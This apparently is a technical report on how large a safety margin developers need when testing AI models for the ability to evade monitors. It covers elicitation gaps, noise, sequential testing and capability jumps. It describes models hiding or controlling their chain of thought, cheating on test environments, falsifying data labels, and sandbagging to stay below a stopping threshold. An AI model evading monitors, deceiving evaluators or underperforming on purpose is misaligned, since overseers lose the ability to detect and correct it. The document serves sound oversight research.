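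A scaffold can also change how many tokens a model needs to reach a given result. In UK AISI's tests, the improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three scaffolds and found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold, although success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 percentage points. People can afford longer attempts when a scaffold uses fewer tokens or when token prices fall. A year after a test, ordinary users may be able to afford performance that only a well-funded evaluator could reach at the time.

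### What carries over to evasion

None of these studies measures the elicitation gap for evasion tests, so a developer has to estimate it from coding, cybersecurity and other fields. The developer can't simply add the percentage-point gains from those fields to an evasion score, because the same improvement moves a score more in the middle of the range than near the ends.

Gains are easier to apply to a different starting score when they are expressed as odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 20% has odds of 0.25. On the rating curve that Engels and colleagues used, an improvement of a given number of rating points always multiplies the odds by the same factor. The table applies three gains to a model with an evasion score of 20. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Pimpale and colleagues, whom Starace cites, and compare light with thorough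 elicitation on a coding benchmark.

| Source of the gain | Score before and after | Odds multiplied by | An evasion score of 20 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's improvements to a GPT-4 agent | 30% → 38% | 1.43 | 26 |
| Thorough elicitation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% → 62.2% | 3.34 | 46 |
| Larger token budget in UK AISI's invented example | 5% → 30% | 8.14 | 67 |

With a stopping point of 20 and an evasion threshold of 50, the margin would easily cover METR's gain and narrowly cover the gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An improvement like the one in UK AISI's example would take the model well past the threshold, even though adding its 25 percentage points to the original 20 gives only 45, which is below the threshold. The conversion assumes that whatever helps a model with coding or hacking helps it just as much with evasion, which nobody has shown.

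The gap is probably larger in evasion tests. Developers have spent years improving their models at coding, because customers pay for it, and evaluators have had years to learn how to test it. Evasion tests are new, and the agents in METR's monitorability experiments had no training for the task and little help from prompts. METR warned in 2024 that dangerous capabilities might have more room for easy improvement than the tasks OpenAI had already worked on. Two weeks of work raised scores by nearly 10 points on a cyber test that UK AISI had been running for some time, so the first two weeks of work on an evasion test might add more.

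The experiments with password-locked models suggest how evaluators could narrow the gap, and what might stop them. Good examples of evasion to train on are scarce, and people may be unable to write any for a model that is better at evasion than they are. Evaluators can still train the model with rewards, because they know whether it did the forbidden task and whether the monitor noticed. But this works badly when the model almost never succeeds to begin with, as is the case for a model far below the threshold. Its low score could mean that it has little ability, or that it succeeded too rarely for the training to work. Developers may also be reluctant to train a model to defeat their own monitor, even if they use a copy and delete it afterwards.

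Other features of evasion should make the gap smaller. In coding, a failed attempt uses up only time and tokens. If a model solves a problem in half its attempts, and each attempt is independent, five attempts give it a 97% chance of at least one solution. But if a model gets past a monitor in half its attempts, and the developer withdraws it the first time it is caught, it has only a 3% chance of making five attempts unnoticed. Part of the gain that McFadyen and colleagues found came from letting models try again, so that part may not apply to evasion.

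On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right, but 8.3 points when they weren't. UK AISI likewise thinks extra compute may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or unreliable. A model trying to evade a monitor usually doesn't learn whether it has succeeded, so the gain without feedback is probably the better guide to evasion, unless the model has somewhere to practise.

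More inference-time compute may let a model plan more carefully, but it also often leads to longer written reasoning, which OpenAI found easier to monitor. Coding tests don't measure this second effect. The balance depends on what the monitor can see. If it sees only the model's actions, the extra reasoning helps the model, possibly without making it any easier to monitor. Because the two effects work against each other, an evasion score could rise with the compute budget for a while and then fall, so evaluators would need to test several budgets and use the highest score.

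The monitor's budget matters too. METR found that evasion seemed to depend on the ratio between the agent's time horizon and the monitor's. If the agent's horizon rose from 2 hours to 14, as in UK AISI's cyber tests, and the monitor stayed the same, that ratio would grow sevenfold. This comparison is loose, because METR measured horizons on different tasks and at a 50% success rate. But a developer could underestimate the risk of evasion if it tested a model on a small budget and then ran it on a large one without giving the monitor more compute. Most side tasks in METR's experiments were short, so a token limit may not have held the agents back much. It would matter more for a model that had to conceal something over days of work.

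### Retested, stored and released models

The margin for later gains depends on how long people will rely on the score. If a developer keeps a model in-house and retests it every three months, the margin has to cover only three months of improvement. The developer can also retest whenever it gives the model a new tool or a larger budget, and withdraw the tool if the score has risen too far.

Measured in rating points, where equal improvements count equally, the allowance could take this form:

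allowance = elicitation gap on the day + gain per month × months until the next test

Suppose the elicitation gap is zero, the monitor stays the same, and new scaffolding and other techniques add 10 rating points a month to a model that starts with an evasion score of 20. The 10-point rate is invented. The score would be about 23 after three months and about 67 after three years without a retest. Real gains would probably slow as people lost interest in an old model, though they might also jump when someone found a better technique.

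When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated the trend in time horizons six months ahead, assuming fast progress. It judged that further development over that period would pose low risk if trends held, but it could not rule out a break in the trend. METR also relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation, the effort to get the best performance from a model. Outside evaluators may not know how much of this effort a developer has made.

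A stored model needs no extra margin if the developer always retests it before using it again. But someone might bring it back relying on its old score, and run it with agent software that didn't exist when the evaluators tested it. Theft is worse, because the developer loses the chance to retest. METR gives stolen weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as one reason for adding a margin for later improvements.

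Deliberately releasing the weights has the same effect. Anyone with enough computing power can then fine-tune the model or build new scaffolding for it, and the developer can't withdraw it. UK AISI notes that people who run such a model can switch off additional monitoring models, and that the developer can no longer patch its weaknesses. The developer's monitors may therefore offer no protection after release, however well the model scored when tested with them. Safety then depends mostly on the tests before release, which need to allow for everything that people might add to the model during its useful life.

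*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, lists how reversible a deployment is as one factor in when developers need to test. Reversibility could also affect the stopping point. A developer might accept a score of 20 for a model it keeps in-house and retests every few months, but require a much lower score before releasing the same model's weights.

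## How much of a measured score is noise?

Elicitation gaps and later improvements both mean that a score understates what a model can do. Chance can raise or lower a score, even if neither the model nor the monitor has changed.

### No evasions in 50 runs

Suppose a model tries to get past a monitor 50 times and the monitor catches it every time. The score is 0, but the model might still succeed now and then. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

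(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 runs the bound is 5.8%. A model with a higher rate than that would produce 50 clean runs less than one time in 20. The same equation gives the number of clean runs needed for any bound:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

| To bound the evasion rate at | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

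A developer with a stopping point of 20 could therefore clear a model that is very weak at evasion with 14 runs. Ruling out rare evasions takes many more runs. Rare evasions can still matter, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time will get through about 100 times in 10,000 attempts. One evasion among the 50 runs, instead of none, would raise the upper bound on the evasion rate from 5.8% to 9.1%.

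For scores further from zero, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary from one sample of questions to another. If *s* is the share of successes in *n* independent runs, then

standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. A model that evades the monitor in 10 of 50 runs scores 20%, with an interval from 9% to 31%. With 80 evasions in 400 runs the score is the same, but the interval shrinks to between 16% and 24%. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. (The formula fails at a score of 0, where it gives an error of 0, so clean results need the earlier calculation.)

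### Runs that resemble each other

Both formulas assume independent runs, but evaluators often build tasks in groups. If a monitor has one blind spot, a model may get past the monitor in every task that involves it and in no others, so fifty runs on tasks that share the blind spot could provide little more information than one.

Miller corrects for this by adding a term for runs in the same group:

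(clustered error)² = (simple error)² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs *i* and *j* within each group, and *s̄* is the average score. When runs in a group succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

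The effect can be much larger when the model never succeeds. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to leave a sandbox and disable a monitoring process while working on an ordinary coding task. OpenAI used 40 coding tasks and 10 flawed sandboxes, and Astra never got past a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions. If OpenAI had run every task once in every sandbox, there would have been 400 runs. If all 400 were independent, the upper bound on Astra's success rate would be 0.7%. If only the coding task affected the outcome, there would be 40 independent results and the bound would be 7%. If only the sandbox affected it, there would be 10 and the bound would be 26%, which is above the illustrative stopping point.

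Repeating the same tasks helps only up to a point. Miller separates the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model's varying answers to each question. If the evaluator asks each of *n* questions *K* times, then

variance = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / *K*) / *n*

Only the second part shrinks as *K* grows. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question four times halves the variance. Repeats can never remove more than two thirds of it, so an evaluator who wants to reduce it further has to add new questions.

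Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran Astra through a simulated research task many times. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs and in none of 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The formula puts the upper bound on the falsification rate in the second set at 0.015%, but this bound applies to a single scenario, and to the model's propensity to deceive, not its ability to evade detection. Apollo considered the low rates weak evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be being tested.

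### Too few hard tasks

Tasks that a model always fails or always completes add little to an estimate of its ability. The informative tasks are those it sometimes completes and sometimes fails, and there are few of these for the strongest models.

METR's time horizons measure autonomy, not evasion, but METR has published more about its errors than evaluators of evasion have about theirs. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old suite. In the same month, METR (2026) published a note by one of the original study's main authors, who thought that many readers overstated the precision of these measurements.

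In March, METR (2026) examined the sources of error in more detail and judged that the largest was the choice of tasks, which often shifts the result by a factor of two in either direction. Its confidence intervals account for this by repeatedly resampling task families, then tasks within them, then attempts. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of research-engineering tasks on which that model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

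A model's estimated time horizon also depends on the choice of curve. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and takes the length at which it crosses 50% as the horizon. A mistake in the fitting had made the curves too shallow, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. As a test, METR also changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better results, because the curve could now drop more steeply.

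A measurement closer to evasion has the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task Astra can do without written reasoning, an ability that would leave a monitor less to read. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the suite had too few hard tasks to show Astra's limit. The estimate depended mostly on how the analysts accounted for the missing hard tasks.

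| Tasks included | Estimated horizon without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| All 31 short-answer benchmarks | 150 minutes |
| The same, plus 10 imaginary benchmarks of much longer tasks, all scored as failures | About 19 minutes |
| Short-answer benchmarks, without those Astra had saturated | 9.2 minutes |
| UK AISI's separate set of competition mathematics problems | 30.9 minutes |

One commenter objected to the imaginary benchmarks because the fitted curve did not predict that Astra would fail them all. The reply was that a curve fitted to near-perfect scores predicts very little, and that Astra already failed many shorter puzzles. Both points seem right. The analysts honestly reported a range of 8 minutes to an hour, but that range makes it difficult to set a stopping point.

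### Cheating, refusals and lower bounds

Evaluators must also decide what counts as a success, and this decision can affect the score more than sampling error does. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the tasks ruled out. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

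| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, and running the same tasks more often would not narrow the gap. Discarding the runs left METR without data for several of the long tasks it most needed, so it was not a neutral compromise. METR considered none of the figures robust and instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

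This 24-fold range would carry over to any prediction of evasion based on the ratio of an agent's horizon to its monitor's. Evasion tests raise the same question directly, because a model may get past the monitor through a flaw in the test. Counting that as a success is the cautious choice unless the developer can show that the flaw exists only in the test. The developer should set the scoring rule before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever rule keeps the score below the stopping point.

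Evaluators also have to choose whether to count refusals when calculating the evasion rate. If a model refuses in 40 of 100 runs, tries in the other 60 and evades the monitor in 15, its evasion rate is 15% of all runs or 25% of the runs in which it tried.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Evasion score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 15/100 | 15% |
| Drop them | 15/60 | 25% |
| Count them as successes | 55/100 | 55% |

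With a stopping point of 20, scaling could continue under the first method but not the second. Under the third, the model is past the evasion threshold of 50. Dropping the refusals assumes that the model would have done equally well on the tasks it refused, which was also the problem with the 45% score in UK AISI's sandbox test. Dropping them also shrinks the sample, which raises the standard error from 3.6 points to 5.6.

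In one of its biology tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious estimate. Astra answered 63% of the 60 questions correctly, and this adjustment raised its score to 90%, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. The adjustment added 27 points, while sampling error on 60 independent questions is about 12 points either way. It is better to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as good practice, because evaluators then have fewer missing results to make assumptions about.

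A score is a lower bound on a model's ability if every error that could be large makes the model look weaker than it is. Poor elicitation, short token budgets and refusals counted as failures all have this effect. OpenAI describes its capability evaluations of Astra as a lower bound because better elicitation might reveal more ability. A lower bound above the stopping point is enough to justify a halt, but if it falls below, the developer must add an allowance for what the test missed before concluding that the model is below that point.

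Other errors can inflate the score. A test may use a weaker monitor than the developer's own, or the model may have seen the questions in training. UK AISI thought this second problem might have inflated its 30.9-minute estimate. A score with errors like these is not a lower bound. Chance can also inflate a score, so a developer who wants a lower bound from 10 evasions in 50 runs should use the bottom of the interval, 9%, rather than the measured 20%.

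### Testing again and again

A developer that keeps scaling has to keep testing, and each test is another chance for noise to push the score up to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20%, a model's true evasion rate stays at 15%, and the developer tests it every month with 100 new, independent runs. The score will reach 20% by chance in about 11% of tests, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 74%.

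The developer could wait for a second high score before halting. That greatly reduces false alarms, but it delays the halt when the danger is real. The last column of the table shows the delay for a model whose true rate has risen to 25%.

| Rule | False alarm within 12 tests, true rate 15% | Average tests until a halt, true rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Halt at the first score of 20 or more | 74% | 1.1 |
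| Halt after two such scores in a row | 11% | 2.3 |

Waiting for confirmation allows a little over a month of further scaling on average. The developer could avoid most of this delay by pausing at the first high score and retesting immediately. The second test should use different tasks, because if the first set happened to suit the model, running it again would probably produce another high score and confirm nothing. Reusing tasks is better for measuring change from one checkpoint to the next, because much of the error from task selection then cancels out. In one of Miller's examples, comparing two models question by question removes a third of the variance.

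Clinical trials have a similar problem, because researchers want to stop early if a drug clearly works or does harm. If they analyse the accumulating results five times and accept a 5% risk of a false positive each time, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of appearing to work at some point. Group sequential designs keep the total at 5% by dividing it between the planned analyses. Pocock's design uses the same threshold of about 1.6% at each of five analyses. O'Brien and Fleming's design starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it to about 4% by the last analysis.

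Copying these rules directly would be a mistake because they make it harder to stop. The main concern in a trial is often approving a drug that doesn't work, whereas the worse error for a developer is continuing to scale a model that has passed the stopping point. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says of capability tests in general that missing a dangerous capability is worse than doing extra testing. Trial committees also often accept weaker evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

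The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the tester set the two risks separately. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish an evasion rate of 10% from one of 20%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm at the lower rate but only a 1% risk of clearing the model at the higher one. It starts with the number 1 and updates it after each run:

- if the model evades the monitor, multiply by 0.20/0.10 = 2
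- if the monitor catches it, multiply by 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89

The developer halts if the number reaches 19.8 and clears the model if it falls to 0.0105. Five evasions in a row are enough for a halt, while clearing the model takes at least 39 runs. The developer can look at the results after every run, because the limits already account for repeated checks. The limits depend on the runs being independent, so related tasks would make the risks of wrongly halting and wrongly clearing the model larger than planned.

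This works for one checkpoint at a time. Further training changes the model, whereas the treatment in a drug trial normally stays the same throughout, so clean runs on last month's checkpoint can't count towards clearing this month's. The developer has to start again each time and divide the permitted risk of a wrong clearance between the checks. To keep the total at 5% over 12 checks, it could allow about 0.4% for each. Bounding the evasion rate at 1% would then take 546 clean runs per check instead of 299.

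## How far can evasion capability jump between two checks?

Even a test with no sampling error measures only one checkpoint. If a model scores 19 and the stopping point is 20, the developer continues training, and the next score could be 22 or 60. The safety margin therefore has to be larger than the biggest possible rise before the developer tests the model again and acts on the result.

That rise depends on how fast evasion capability grows and how much training takes place in the meantime. Developers can measure training in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. If a model gains *g* rating points each time effective compute doubles, then

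largest rise = *g* × (*k* + *d*)

Here *k* is the number of doublings between tests, and *d* is the further training, also in doublings, that the developer completes while evaluators run the test and managers decide what to do. Rating points come from the chess-style curve that Engels and colleagues used, on which a model must gain about 240 points to raise its evasion score from 20 to 50. The growth rates below are invented.

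| Points gained per doubling | Doublings between tests | Doublings before acting | Largest rise (points) | A score just under 20 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 26 |
| 60 | 2 | 0 | 120 | 33 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.5 | 150 | 37 |
| 120 | 2 | 0.5 | 300 | 58 |

A developer can reduce *d* to zero by pausing the run while evaluators work, but that leaves expensive computers idle. If training continues, *d* depends on how long the tests take. OpenAI can respond to an incident within minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model reached the live internet during a training run in September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Outside testing is much slower. Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra took three days, and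 UK AISI did not have time to finish testing how well monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent.

### Crossings that the tests miss

A developer may also act late because the tests fail to show that the model has passed the stopping point. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled this delay mathematically. They put dangerous capabilities on a single scale and call the AI system's true level *y*. Tests aimed above *y* never detect a capability. Tests aimed below it detect the capability at a rate *r*, the "test sensitivity", which can vary along the scale. Evaluators report the highest level any test detected, so their estimate can be too low but never too high.

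If *r* is constant, the chance that the tests have revealed a crossing of some level *y*\* by the time the system reaches *y* is

*P*(crossing detected) = 1 − e^(−*r*(*y* − *y*\*))

Suppose the stopping point is 20 on the number line from 0 to 100, and the sensitivity is 0.1 per point.

| True level | Chance that a test has shown the model to be past 20 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 63% |
| 40 | 86% |
| 50 | 95% |

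In one case out of 20, the model would reach the evasion threshold of 50 before any test showed that it had passed 20. The average shortfall in the estimate, which Bova and colleagues call its bias, is about 1/*r*, or 10 points. If evaluators have no tests for levels between 20 and 35, the chance of detecting that the model has passed 20 by the time it reaches 50 drops from 95% to 78%.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe capabilities. Tests near the frontier keep the estimate up to date, and the more severe ones limit how far a model can get unnoticed. They measure the lag in units of AI progress, so a developer could add it to the rise from spacing and delay. However, they acknowledge that *r* is usually hard to estimate accurately. The formula also treats *r* as a property of the tests, although a model good at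 evasion might lower it.

### A reassuring result, overtaken in six months

In March 2026, evidence suggested that models were far from able to hide their reasoning. OpenAI and several universities had built CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that each combine an ordinary benchmark question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. A model that can't avoid certain words in its chain of thought probably can't leave out a plan either.

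The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Blockchain News (2026) reported that telling models they were being monitored raised their scores only slightly. Prompts that researchers had optimised for certain types of instruction helped with those types but not with new ones. OpenAI concluded that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor but warned that this could change.

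Even then, The Decoder pointed out that the study had not tried to increase control through fine-tuning, and that nobody knew why the scores were so low. Without an explanation, nobody could say what would raise them.

In September, OpenAI published much higher scores for Astra. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared models on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. UK AISI also ran its own test of control. The last column of the table shows how a model's evasion score of 20 would change if its odds of evading detection rose by the same factor.

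| Test and models | Score before and after | Odds multiplied by | An evasion score of 20 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-Control, GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7% → 16.1% | 11.1 | 74 |
| CoT-Control, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 16.1% → 60.9% | 8.1 | 67 |
| UK AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 48% → 93% | 14.4 | 78 |

Any of these steps would take a model from the stopping point to well past the threshold. In percentage points, the second CoT-Control step is about three times as large as the first, but in odds it is slightly smaller. So the rapid growth had already begun when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1%, which still looked fairly low. Someone who expected the odds to rise elevenfold again would have predicted 68% for the next model, not far from Astra's 60.9%.

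Models have also become much better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured this by making models answer mathematics problems immediately. It then calculated each model's time horizon, using Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long the problems would take a median participant in the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. UK AISI's estimate of this kind of time horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra.

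That is an almost ninefold increase from one model to the next. Ward, Gould and Woodruff had found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon on a broader set of tasks doubled roughly once a year. At that rate, a ninefold increase would take about three years. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and Astra may have seen some of UK AISI's problems in training. But even if the increase was only half as large as UK AISI estimated, a margin based on the yearly trend would have been far too small.

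### Proxies and direct tests

A model's ability to control its written reasoning and its ability to do without it are both proxies for evasion capability. UK AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it could do so. In some of OpenAI's later experiments, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors, according to Inc. Russia. A jump in a proxy is therefore a reason to test evasion directly, but it doesn't mean that evasion capability has risen by the same amount.

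OpenAI's direct tests of Astra gave very different results depending on what the monitor could see. In one test, researchers told models to do badly on multiple-choice questions and hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time, but caught Astra less than 11% of the time. Against that monitor, the evasion score rose from about 0 to about 89 in a single release. In a separate set of sabotage tasks, a specialised monitor that also saw the model's actions caught Astra almost every time.

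A developer therefore has to measure jumps against the tools it would rely on. If it relies mainly on reading the chain of thought, the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was larger than almost any margin could cover. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) about eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. According to a passage from the GPT-6.2 card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

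### Inside a training run

These steps are all between released models. A developer that tests checkpoints could see the same growth in smaller steps, unless it all happens at once. Suppose a training run adds 418 rating points, the size of the step from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol on CoT-Control, and the developer tests ten evenly spaced checkpoints. If growth is steady, each interval adds about 42 points, which raises a score of 20 to only 24 by the next test. If half the growth falls within one interval, the score rises from 20 to 45. That is still below the threshold, but it leaves a margin of only about 30 rating points for delay and every other error.

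There is very little public data on how evenly these abilities grow. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Earlier models had not shown this pattern. OpenAI did not publish scores for individual checkpoints. Blockchain News reported that in the March study, the score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. At such low scores, a tenfold change equals about 400 rating points, so control can change as much within one run as it did between releases. Because control rose in Astra but fell in the OLMo model, a developer can't safely assume from past runs that reinforcement learning will reduce control.

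In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how its models changed during training, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to Inc. Russia, it linked the loss of readable reasoning to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as growing ability. These causes matter for the margin because they produce different kinds of jump.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, should be the easiest stage to track because developers can save checkpoints throughout. But progress from one model to the next has been uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. A developer who had estimated growth from the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would have expected a much smaller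 improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is partly a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts but doesn't rule out.

A new architecture is harder to allow for because the developer chooses it before the run begins, so there are no checkpoints between the old design and the new one. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance also makes models reveal less of their thinking. OpenAI was quite confident that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Both claims can be true, because a model may write down less of its thinking without being any better at controlling what it does write.

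Reinforcement learning seems to need the closest checks, at least for models like Astra. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training. It found that control over the chain of thought rose with the ability to work without written reasoning, but it was still investigating why. Text generated by earlier models may also matter, since a new model trained on it could pick up their habits of reasoning. That change would come with the new data, so a developer who tested only at fixed intervals of compute might miss it.

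### Are sudden jumps real?

Researchers have disagreed about sudden jumps in capability since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger models have but smaller ones lack, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose steeply.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets most digits right still scores zero. When they gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size. Larger tests also showed that small models' success rates were low but not zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models by choosing a harsh enough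 metric. But they did not claim that abilities can never appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument helps with forecasting, but it doesn't make the jumps harmless. Evading a monitor is closer to a sum graded without partial credit, because a model that conceals 19 actions but reveals the 20th has still been caught. The all-or-nothing score measures what the developer cares about, even though it poorly predicts what will happen next.

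Suppose a model has to get through 20 steps without a mistake, and its chance of success at each step is *q*. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task is *q*²⁰, which is about 1% when *q* is 80% and about 36% when *q* is 95%. The table shows a model whose odds of success on a single step rise by a factor of 1.68 from each check to the next.

| Check | Success on a single step | Success on all 20 steps |
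|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 2 | 87% | 6% |
| 3 | 92% | 18% |
| 4 | 95% | 36% |
| 5 | 97% | 54% |

With a stopping point of 20, the developer continues after the third check and has to halt after the fourth. If halting takes as long as the usual gap between checks, the model reaches 54 by then and is past the threshold, even though its skill at each step has grown at a steady rate.

A recent cybersecurity test produced a much sharper jump. UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The network had no deliberately planted way in, as AISI's *Cyber Testing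 of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains, so a model had to find a route and follow it to the end. A model could score zero on a test like this because it is very bad at most of the steps or because it is not quite good enough at any of them.

### Earlier warning from single steps

Scoring each step separately helps to tell these cases apart. Between the first two checks in the 20-step example, success on the whole task rises from 1% to 6%. In 50 runs, that is an average of 0.6 successes at the first check and 3.1 at the second, a difference that chance could easily hide. If evaluators score all 20 steps in each run, they have 1,000 results instead of 50. The rise in per-step success from 80% to 87% is then more than four times the standard error of the difference, assuming the steps are independent. After three checks, the developer could see that the odds of success on each step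 were rising by a steady factor, and could predict the whole-task success rates of 36% and 54% before the model reached them.

With an 80% success rate per step, a model attempts only about five steps on average before it fails. To get those 1,000 results, evaluators therefore need to put it back on course after a failure or start some runs partway through the task.

An evasion test can also measure a model's ability to plan separately from its ability to carry out the plan unnoticed. OpenAI ran one set of sabotage tasks both with and without step-by-step guidance. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting past monitors that read only the model's reasoning, and its advantage was particularly clear with guidance. A high score with guidance and a low one without it suggests that the model is limited by its planning. The developer should then expect the unguided score to rise as planning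 improves, and could base its stopping point on the guided score.

OpenAI's results also give some support to treating evasion as a series of steps, at each of which the model might give itself away. When Astra reasoned for longer in OpenAI's sandbox test, it got past the monitor of its reasoning less often, apparently because it had more opportunities to mention the forbidden task. A useful step score would be the chance that a model gives itself away in each stretch of reasoning or each action. If that chance falls from 5% to 1%, the model's chance of getting through 20 steps unnoticed rises from 36% to 82%.

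Real steps are rarely independent or equally hard. If a model succeeds 95% of the time at each of 19 steps and never at the last, its average step score is about 90%, yet it always fails the task. If it became as good at the last step as at the others, its score on the whole task would jump from 0% to about 36%. Evaluators should report the score for each type of step and watch the weakest one most closely. They can also have a person complete that step for the model, which shows how far the overall score would rise if the model learned to do it alone.

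## Does a margin still work if the model underperforms on purpose?

Scoring single steps, guiding the model and repeating runs all assume that the model is trying to do well. If it is sandbagging, evaluators may precisely measure a score that the model has chosen. Elicitation gaps and noise distort a score, but the score still tends to rise as the model improves. Sandbagging can stop the score from rising at all, most likely once the model has become good at evasion.

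### How a model could cross the threshold unnoticed

Let *m* be a model's true evasion capability and *s* its score on the test. Leave aside noise and the ordinary elicitation gap. If the model wants to look weak, then

- below the threshold, *s* ≈ *m*, because the detection tools would probably catch it holding back
- above the threshold, *s* can be anything from 0 to *m*

Suppose a model can evade the tests once its capability level reaches 50, and the developer stops scaling at a score of 20. A model whose true level is 35 scores about 35, so the developer halts. A model whose true level is 70 can underperform on purpose, so it might score 70, 35 or 12. If it scores 12, the developer continues scaling.

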